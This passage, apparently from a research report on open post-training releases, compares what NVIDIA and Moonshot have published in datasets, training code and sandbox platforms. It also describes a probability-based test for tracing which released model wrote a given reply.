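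Among the developers discussed here whose releases are documented, NVIDIA has released the most of the three kinds of material. *Motif 3* cites a public collection of NVIDIA's post-training datasets. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, the company's full post-training software is also open under the Apache 2.0 licence, including NeMo-RL, which runs the training, and NeMo-Gym, which supplies environments. An outsider can read this code to find out whether an environment ends after one reply from the policy or continues, and which messages are left out of the loss. For example, NVIDIA's loader for OpenAssistant ignores the mark for synthetic messages, which can be learned only from the code.

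But code alone doesn't show which settings a developer chose for a particular model. An outsider would need the run's configuration file and list of datasets.

Diogenes and Oratis's notes list six engineering repositories that Moonshot released with Kimi K3, including the sandbox platform it used for training on tool-using tasks. Researchers can use the platform to study how commands and results enter a history, but they would need Moonshot's tasks or logs to learn what the training histories contained.

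When records are missing, researchers can run a weaker test using released weights. They can compute the probability that each candidate model assigns to a1 after u1, since a model tends to assign unusually high probability to its own writing. But a model fine-tuned on someone else's a1 will also assign it high probability, so the test works best on models released before the conversation entered anyone's training data. The test also can't distinguish neighbouring checkpoints that write in nearly the same way.
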